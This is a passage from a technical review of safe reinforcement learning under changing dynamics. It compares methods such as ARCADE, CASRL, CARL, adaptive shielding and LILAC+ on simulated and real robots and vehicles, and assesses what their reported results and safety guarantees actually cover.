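To estimate the probability of a change, ARCADE compares how likely the latest prediction error would be with and without one. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 if nothing has changed and 0.4 just after a change, and changes occur at 1% of steps. An error of 0.2 then means a 1.6% probability of a change, and an error of 0.4 means 82%. A large error can still be noise, so ARCADE keeps several possible histories of changes and weights their predictions by how well they explain the data.

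Yadav and colleagues tested this on a simulated cartpole, pushing the cart and reducing the masses of the cart and pole by 10% during each run. ARCADE's cumulative prediction error was 5.8, compared with 10.3 without change detection and 24.0 for a model that never updated. On recorded flights of a real quadrotor, its error was only 1% lower than that of Proto-MPC, which interpolates between pretrained models. The payloads in those flights weighed 75 to 175 g, within the 10 to 200 g range of the training flights. In a harder test, the quadrotor dropped its payload mid-flight. Yadav and colleagues report that it followed its path more accurately with ARCADE than with the baselines.

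These results concern prediction and tracking, and so does ARCADE's theorem, which bounds the total prediction error. When the model is uncertain, the controller increases the penalty for straying from the planned path but doesn't tighten the limits on the state, so a quadrotor flying beside a wall would get no extra clearance after the dynamics change.

Forgetting also causes problems when the old conditions return, because a planner that has forgotten how to handle dry roads must relearn this after the thaw. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares eight algorithms, some of them designed to retain earlier learning, and concludes that existing methods don't solve the problem of learning safely through repeated changes. One algorithm, CF-EWC, forgot less and sometimes earned more reward, but it didn't reliably satisfy the safety constraints.

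### Meta-learning a model that adapts quickly

Meta-learning trains a model across varied environments so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. A common version, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), searches for starting weights $\theta$ that predict well after a gradient step on recent data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{next}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{recent}}(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

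Here $L$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the model's only parameter is the predicted braking, which starts at 6 m/s² after training on roads where the true value was 4 or 8. The car is now on ice, where the true value is 4. With a squared error and noise-free data, one step with $\alpha=0.5$ moves the parameter to exactly 4. With $\alpha=1$, it alternates between 2 and 6 indefinitely.

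Nagabandi and colleagues applied this idea to a neural dynamics model in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the cautious planner CARL, write that the tests showed real robots could adapt quickly to miscalibrations, but that the method doesn't account for safety. Chen, Liu and colleagues add in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) that the model doesn't estimate its uncertainty. A planner that uses it therefore has no basis for widening its safety margin during the first few updates, when the predictions are likely to be worst.

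### Inferring the hidden conditions

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, CASRL (context-aware safe reinforcement learning), takes no gradient steps within an episode. It infers the hidden conditions from the transitions recorded so far in the episode, $C$, and predicts the next state as a sum of two parts:

$$s'=h(s,a)+g(s,a,C).$$

The prior model $h$ comes from a simulator without disturbances. The network $g$ predicts a correction to $h$ for the current conditions, along with the uncertainty of that correction. If braking was weak in the car's last few braking steps, $g$ can lower the predicted braking throughout the next plan, so the planner no longer has to treat the difference between dry and icy roads as noise. $g$ may need only a few transitions to make this adjustment, but the car has to brake to produce them.

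CASRL plans with CEM and particles, as PETS does, but scores each plan by its average over the worst outcomes. In the experiments, it also penalised every step at which any particle left the safe states, heavily enough that one unsafe step outweighed all the reward in a plan. CASRL then repeats the safety check using $h$ alone, which gives some protection while $g$ is still inaccurate. This extra check assumes an undisturbed system, so it is less useful the further the real system is from the simulator.

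Chen and colleagues used two simulated tasks whose conditions changed only between episodes. In one, a cartpole had to swing up its pole without exceeding limits on the angle. Pretraining used a pole length of 0.6 m and two masses of 0.6 kg each, and each later episode drew all three from between 0.2 and 1.0. In the other, a robot arm had to deliver medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved differently in each episode.

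PETS, one of the baselines, did better than the other methods early in training in most environments, but then stopped improving. PCPO, another baseline, needed far more samples, and the disturbances limited its performance even after it converged. CASRL had fewer violations and more reward than a MAML-based model, especially with the robot arm. The check with $h$ reduced violations significantly with little loss of reward.

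Chen and colleagues' method didn't make early learning safe. In the medicine task, the violation rate jumped near the start of training, when the robot learned to move its arm close enough to touch the patient. After training, most of the cartpole violations occurred at the corners of the range of conditions, where the pole and cart differed most from those in pretraining. Chen and colleagues didn't test conditions outside that range.

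### CARL and practice where failure is harmless

CARL (cautious adaptation in reinforcement learning) is meant for environments that may lie outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues first train a PETS agent in varied simulated environments where failure does no harm. The agent then enters a new environment, where a catastrophe ends the episode.

Each pretraining episode uses a randomly chosen environment, and the agent gets no information about which one it is. The ensemble learns to predict the next state and the probability of a catastrophe. In the new environment, CARL uses these predictions to plan cautiously in one of two ways.

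CARL (Reward) scores a plan by averaging only the worst half of its predicted rewards. A plan that earns 10 in half of its simulated futures and 0 in the rest scores 0, so it ranks below a plan that always earns 4.

CARL (State) keeps the ordinary average reward $R(A)$ but subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_{\lambda}(A)=R(A)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\text{number of networks that predict a catastrophe at step }i}{B}.$$

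Here $B$ is the number of networks and $H$ is the length of the plan. A network's prediction for a step counts as a warning if it gives a catastrophe a probability above 50%. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10{,}000B$, so each warning subtracts 10,000 points from the plan's score. The best agent on half-cheetah earned only about 1,400 points, so in practice this is close to the worst-case rule. Unlike that rule, CARL can still choose the plan with the fewest warnings when every plan has at least one.

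Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What varied | Pretraining | New environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Pole length | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Driving round a corner | Car width | 0.05–0.10 | 0.075–0.20 | Car touches the road's edge |
| Half-cheetah | Disabled joint | Other joints | Front foot | Head touches the floor |
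| Robot hand rotating two balls | Ball size | 0.026–0.027 | 0.0255–0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

PETS couldn't learn the hand task, so CARL used PDDM there, a planner with deterministic networks and a stronger search.

The most informative baseline used the same pretraining as CARL and continued to learn in the new environment, but planned without caution. Another applied MAML to PPO, with 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL. The third, RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs the robot, and it had 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL.

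Zhang and colleagues plot the average number of catastrophes, out of a possible 30 for cartpole and driving and 450 for the hand. Within the training range, the planner without caution already had few catastrophes, and CARL (State) performed slightly worse on cartpole and driving. Caution helped more outside that range. When the car was twice as wide as the widest in pretraining, every other method hit the road's edge on nearly every attempt. CARL (State) hit it much less often, improved as it adapted, and was the only method to complete the turn.

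CARL (State) had the fewest catastrophes on half-cheetah with the front foot disabled. The planner without caution and the longer-trained version of RARL both earned nearly 1,200 points, but RARL had a catastrophe every time. In the hand task, CARL (State) dropped the balls less often than the planner without caution at all six ball sizes. CARL (Reward) dropped them more often than either of them, so avoiding low rewards is not a reliable substitute for predicting catastrophes.

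Caution stopped working further from the training range. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL (State) only delayed the failure. Making CARL more cautious didn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the warning threshold from 50% to 25%, the car often didn't take the turn, and it sometimes hit parts of the road's edge it hadn't encountered in pretraining.

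CARL also keeps two of the weaknesses described in the previous section. It retrains on the new data together with all the pretraining data, which makes learning more stable but adaptation slower. After ten full-length episodes in the new environment, the new data would make up about 16% of the total for cartpole and 9% for half-cheetah. Because the networks are not given recent transitions as input, they can also model differences between the pretraining environments as random noise.

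### A shield tested outside its training range

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine context inference with a filter on a trained policy's actions. Their model is a weighted sum of $k$ pretrained functions:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ stay fixed. A least-squares fit to the observed transitions gives the weights $b_i$, which the policy also receives as a description of the current conditions.

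When the robot is close to danger, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each action's predicted safety margin, and rejects the action if the result isn't positive. The allowance comes from conformal calibration and changes with recent errors. Suppose the shield predicts that an action will leave the robot 12 cm from a hazard. With an allowance of 10 cm the action passes, but if larger errors raise the allowance to 14 cm, it fails. If every action fails, the shield executes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

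Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Settings ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 in tests, which also had more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, consistently achieved a good balance of high reward and few violations, although the baselines had the advantage of receiving the true values of the hidden parameters. CPO and Saute also kept violations low, but earned less reward. Each method had only three training runs, all in simulation.

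The accompanying theorem is weaker than these results might suggest. It bounds the long-run average cost per step by

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate of the error allowance and $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield can't find a safe action. With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, the limit is 6.9%. But a long-run average is unaffected by any finite burst of violations, so the theorem allows a crash in the first seconds after a change. The shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, which is too short for a fast vehicle to stop.

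### Planning for several possible dynamics

A controller can also check each action against several models instead of relying on one estimate. Some barrier-function methods keep a set of possible parameter values and shrink it as data arrive. According to *LBA-CBF* (2026), the standard version assumes constant parameters, so the set doesn't expand again when the dynamics change.

The method in *LBA-CBF* keeps a fixed bank of models and measures each one's prediction error over a recent window. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition for every model whose error is close to the lowest. Suppose a car has three models, which assume braking rates of 4, 6 and 8 m/s². While the car cruises, all three predict its motion equally well, so the controller leaves enough room for the weakest braking, a caution the car needs before it first brakes on ice.

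A hard stop on a dry road would rule out the two lower rates until that stop drops out of the window. If the car reaches ice before then, the controller will still plan for strong braking. A shorter window reduces this risk but makes the car drive slowly more often. The bank must also contain a suitable model. If the true rate is 3 m/s², all three models are wrong, but the best of them still passes because the test compares the models only with each other.

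Zhang and colleagues at Freiburg use a loss called UDUC to make an ensemble's networks differ. This also prepares a controller for several possible dynamics, but the networks' differences may not resemble the change that eventually occurs.

### Staying safe before the model catches up

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that the main danger is often the period in which the agent is still detecting a change and adapting to it. His method, LILAC+, compares the speed of adaptation that a predicted change requires with the speed that the agent can achieve:

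$$\rho_t=\frac{\text{predicted change in conditions per step}}{\text{change per step that the agent can handle}}.$$

LILAC+ tightens its constraints when $\rho_t$ exceeds 1. For example, a remaining cost budget of 5 over 100 steps normally allows 0.05 per step, but with $\rho_t=2$ and a suitable weight, the allowance falls to 0.025. LILAC+ estimates what the agent can handle from the largest recent change that the safety layer managed without using its fallback.

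In a simulated highway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than a method with a fixed constraint and earned competitive reward. But it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to infer them. It also predicted changes by counting past ones, so it would be poor at predicting a change that had never happened before.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that infers the conditions from transitions at the start of each episode. It forecasts how the conditions will change in later episodes and accepts only plans that keep enough clearance across the forecast's uncertainty range. If no plan passes, the car takes a conservative action, such as braking while staying in its lane.

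The evaluation used the same merging task, with a 30% chance that conditions would change after each episode. The collision rate was 17.5% without a safety layer and 6.7% with a fixed constraint. Inferring the current conditions lowered it to 2.7%. Adding the forecast lowered it only slightly, to 2.0%, and calibrating the forecast's uncertainty to allow for its errors lowered it to 0.2%. The full method also let cars pass closer together than the fixed constraint did.

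The published filter checks the third step of a plan, for example, against the conditions forecast for the third episode ahead, even though conditions stay constant within an episode. This makes the role of forecasting harder to judge, because some of the benefit may come from checking plans against a wider range of conditions. The tests described as outside the training range mostly changed how often conditions switched, so the tests on other road layouts, where the safety layer again reduced collisions, are better evidence that the method can cope with new situations.

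The fallback also needs to be safe under the new dynamics. Braking is a sensible response to dense traffic, but it no longer works as expected on ice. The safety arguments for LILAC+ and the forecasting method hold only under certain assumptions. LILAC+ assumes, among other things, sufficiently accurate detection and prediction, a limit on how much conditions change, and a safe action or fallback that is always available, and an unexpected patch of ice can violate all three.

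*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses the closely related problem of learning unknown dynamics during a single run while staying safe throughout. A controller that starts with unknown dynamics can be cautious from its first action, but after an unnoticed change, a controller may still use the narrow margins that were safe on the old system.

Gradual change is easier to handle because the controller can collect data while the system still behaves much like its model. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) limits how quickly its model can change and tightens the constraints when predictions are uncertain. Under these conditions, it claims recursive feasibility and continued safety while the model adapts. In its test with gradual drift, ordinary MPC with a fixed model tracked its target poorly,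 while robust MPC with a fixed margin remained feasible but was overly cautious.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) adds a learned correction to a known model and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst error within stated bounds. It claims that the system then stays safe with a chosen probability at all times, however inaccurate the learned correction is, so the guarantee would also cover the adaptation period after an abrupt change. For a car driving onto ice, the guarantee holds only if the bounds already allow for the loss of grip before the car reaches the ice.
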